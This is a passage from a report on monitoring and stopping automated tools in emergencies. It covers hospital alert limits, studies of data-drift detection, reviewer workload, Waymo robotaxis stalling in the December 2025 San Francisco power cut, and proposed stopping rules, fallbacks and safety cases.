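The formula also assumes that every alert comes from a different patient. The ward alert scores everyone hourly, so one sick patient can set it off several times. If the usual 36 alerts came from 12 patients with three alerts each, the upper limit would be about 67, and a day with 60 alerts would fall within it. The hospital can avoid this problem by counting each patient once a day. Even then, many of today's patients were also there yesterday, so two high days in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. It is safer to base the limits on how much the daily counts varied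 in past months.

An alert count above the limit doesn't show what caused the rise. The sepsis alerts that Michigan paused could have surged because patients were sicker or because the model had become less accurate, according to University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. To find out which, a hospital has to check what happened to the flagged patients. In the earlier ward examples, 74% of alerts were right in a severe wave of a familiar infection, but only 17% were right with a new disease. If staff followed 30 flagged patients for a day, they would expect about 22 true cases in the severe wave and about 5 with the new disease.

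### Experiments on detecting shift

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested whether monitoring would have detected the arrival of COVID-19. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at an Ontario hospital system between 2016 and 2020, and a model that checks each image for 14 findings. One method tracked the model's AUC, and another, which requires no diagnoses, compared recent images and model outputs with earlier ones.

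The AUC barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19, while comparing images and outputs detected a change after a delay. The stable AUC may mean only that the model still recognised the 14 findings, not that it could recognise COVID-19. The AUC also depended on labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that such labels can become unreliable when the patient population changes.

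Their method needed many images. In one test, they replaced part of the recent sample with X-rays of men. With 500 images, the method never found a significant difference, even when they replaced half of the sample. With 4,000 images, it found one once they had replaced 40%. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 X-rays. The method's sensitivity also varied across groups. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that some changes may escape any such test because hospitals often don't record the attribute that matters.

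In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use up to August 2020 and compared its outputs over a moving 14-day window. They found no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years, but with the moving window they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

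They also simulated retraining the model whenever the monitor detected a shift, which worked better than leaving the model unchanged. But the size of the benefit is doubtful. The paper reports that retraining raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the groups of diagnoses that the paper reports. The best results also required 1,000 hospital stays to test for a shift and 60 days of data for retraining. A hospital that admits 20 patients a day would need 50 days to reach 1,000 stays.

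A monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or brightening them, and ran them through two public models. A monitor of the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs in 52%. When the team changed the internal representation in six ways that left every output the same, the first monitor raised an alarm all six times and the second never did. The change in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the predicted probabilities had worsened. Both models had failed the study's own accuracy requirement before the experiment began, so these results show what the monitors measure, not how they would perform in a clinic.

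None of these studies examined whether monitoring improved anyone's health. They support checking outcomes after an alarm, but not concluding from the alarm alone that the tool has failed, or from the lack of an alarm that it is working.

### Human review under load

Human review takes time, and staff have less of it in an emergency. In the invented hospital, a nurse spends ten minutes on each alert, so 36 alerts take six hours a day and 60 take ten. One nurse on an eight-hour shift can answer 48 of the 60, so she has to leave the other 12 or spend less time with each patient.

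Reviewers also need information that the tool lacks, such as a new pulse reading that a nurse takes at the bedside. A doctor in an office who approves a list of discharges sees the same outdated readings that the model used, so both can make the same mistake.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that review is not a real safeguard if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They cite experiments in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and in which explanations did not reliably help. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at a situation first, which suggests that a heavy workload makes this worse. These experiments are reasonable evidence of a risk, but they don't show how many errors a tired nurse on a crowded ward would miss.

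Kasneci and Kasneci propose, as one remedy, making reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. A hospital could go further and ask doctors to record their own judgement before they see the tool's score. If either step takes an extra minute per case, it adds an hour of work for every 60 cases. A check that adds less work is to compare how often reviewers overrule the tool with how often it is wrong. If an audit finds errors in one case in ten and doctors overrule the tool in one case in a hundred, they are accepting at least nine-tenths of the errors.

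How much review is needed also depends on what happens while a case waits. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes systems that need a person's approval before they act from systems that act alone while a person watches and can intervene. Requiring approval gives people more control, but when requests arrive faster than people can answer them, the actions waiting for approval stop.

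### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was running about 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that many of them stopped, some in the middle of intersections.

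According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On the day of a large power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up and some cars waited in the road. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule early on as a precaution, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

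Independent reports broadly support this explanation but show more serious consequences. Waymo told California's regulator that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and that over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, so they averaged about two long stops each. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. KQED also reports that people had to retrieve 62 cars, which fits the remaining 4% of stops.

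A count of stops doesn't show how long they lasted, and Waymo declined to disclose this at a city hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The company's post mentions neither. It says Waymo suspended service to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles, but the suspension came late. Texts published in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) show that the mayor told Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m., roughly two hours after telling a newspaper that it was still operating. A manager later explained that the company wanted riders to reach their destinations, and it had also relied on the power company's optimistic repair estimates.

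The backlog also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders, which should have helped clear the cars. The city's emergency staff called it 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Axios reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, which the company's post doesn't mention, so lost connections may have caused some of the delay.

The company had about 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide, KQED reports. That can be plenty on an ordinary day, when cars need help independently of one another. If each car needs help 1% of the time, about 30 need it at once. But if 800 cars need help at the same time and each request takes one minute, 70 people need more than 11 minutes to answer them all, even if all of them are on duty and no other city needs help. In practice it may take longer. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so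 workers may have to move cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo's main fix was to reduce requests for help from its cars. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to request help at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should help in the next power cut, but other events can also stop many cars at once. In July 2026, cars ran out of charge in holiday traffic and blocked streets for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused service again after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

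Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer serious crashes in San Francisco than human drivers. Even if that is right, a record from ordinary days is weak evidence of what happens when the whole fleet needs help. The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), wants regulators to require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. A hospital could run a similar test by simulating a day on which half of its patients trigger alerts.

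### Stopping rules and fallback

Waymo had the power to suspend its service but used it only after cars had blocked emergency crews. An institution can decide much earlier what would make it stop. For the ward alert, the rules might be:

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Authority | The medical director, or a named deputy on each shift, can switch the alert off without a meeting |
| Triggers | The alert misses 11 of 25 consecutive true cases, a tenth of its inputs are missing for an hour, or alerts wait more than 30 minutes |
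| Fallback | Nurses calculate NEWS2 by hand and visit patients on a fixed schedule |
| Expiry | The alert goes off after 30 days unless the director renews it on the basis of new results |
| Log | The system saves every score, with its inputs, software version, threshold and the action staff took |
| Reopening | A named doctor reviews affected patients, and patients can ask for a review |

A good trigger rarely stops a working tool and usually stops a failing one. If the trigger is missing 11 or more of 25 true cases, an alert that still catches 80% of true cases will set it off in only about one test in 180. An alert whose sensitivity has dropped to 50% will set it off in nearly four tests out of five. With five true cases a day, each test takes five days. An unusual number of alerts should prompt an investigation but not an automatic stop, since the patients may really be sicker and need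 the alert most.

Triggers also need to be numerical. The Army's warning to Patriot crews gave no number, but the crews could easily have followed an instruction to restart every eight hours.

The fallback has to work when many cases need it at once. If one self-driving car can't handle a situation, stopping and waiting for help is a sensible fallback, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city. A hospital that has let its nurses forget how to calculate NEWS2 doesn't have a usable fallback either. It could rehearse by switching the alert off for one shift a month and timing how long nurses take to score every patient.

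With an expiry date, whoever wants to keep the tool has to justify keeping it. Without one, use can continue for years, as the legal authorisation for COViage has.

The log must include people the tool did not flag. Suppose the field ward finds that its discharge score has been faulty for ten days. If the ward kept only the alerts, it can't identify the patients who were sent home partly because of low scores. With a full log, staff can call them that afternoon. A benefits agency could use the same kind of record to reopen refused claims and pay what it owes. Decisions that can't be reversed need stricter review before they are made.

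These rules are based on engineering judgement. The cases make them plausible, but none of the studies above compared institutions with and without such rules.

### Preparing before an emergency

An organisation can do much of this work before an emergency. It can start by asking the developer to list the conditions the tool depends on, such as vital signs being recorded every four hours, and turn each into an automatic check. The list should also include the organisation's own assumptions. For example, Waymo's support system depended on only a few cars needing help at once.

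A safety case is an argument, based on such a list and backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. A validity case covers whether an output supports a conclusion, and a safety case also covers what happens when the output is wrong or missing. Kasneci and Kasneci want safety cases for AI to include results gathered over time in realistic working conditions. For a ward alert, that would mean testing how it performs when the ward is short-staffed and the network fails.

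A manufacturer can also seek permission for repairs in advance by asking the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with its device. The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and how it will control the risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a new intercept once a hospital has 600 local cases, if the repaired model does better on patients whose data were not used to fit it. The FDA expects planned changes to keep a device within its intended use, so a plan suits recalibration for a new wave of patients better than a switch from nurse alerts to discharge decisions. A plan also can't guarantee that an update will help. Subasri and colleagues warn that a model that keeps learning can lose what it learned earlier, or learn from outcomes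 that its own warnings have changed.

*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* argues for coordinating preventive work of this kind with monitoring and repair. Such a programme needs staff, which favours large hospitals. Smaller ones could gain more from sharing what goes wrong. In August 2026, the patient safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A hospital flooded with sepsis alerts in spring 2020 might have learned from such a network that others had the same problem, weeks before it had enough cases to study the problem alone.

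Shared reports will still leave out most of the cases that a tool fails to flag. They also help only if someone acts on them in time, which the Army failed to do with the Israeli data on the Patriot.
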